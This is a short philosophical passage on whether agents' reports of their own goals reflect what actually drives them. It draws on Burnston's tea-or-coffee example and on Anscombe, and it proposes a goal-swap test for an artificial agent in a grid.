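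Most of the models cannot report their goals. If a modeller added a way to do so, the reports might not be based on what actually drove the model's behaviour. Burnston describes someone at the front of a lengthening queue who can't decide between tea and coffee. The pressure lowers her threshold for deciding, and she takes whichever she has in mind. Afterwards she may explain her choice by saying how badly she slept, although that didn't determine it. He thinks people are sometimes right about their reasons, however. Someone who has a beer because it sounds good and she has no work to do may know that these were her reasons, even though she knows nothing about the underlying mechanism.

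An experimenter could test where an artificial agent's reports come from by secretly changing its stored goal from A to B while it stands in cell 4, then asking where it is going before it moves. If it answers "B", its report depends on the goal that will guide its action. If it answers correctly only after it starts walking, it is probably inferring its goal from its own movement. An agent that passed this test would still differ from the agents in Anscombe's account. She held that an agent's knowledge of what they are doing is part of what makes the action intentional, whereas this agent would walk to B in the same way if the experimenter removed its ability to report.
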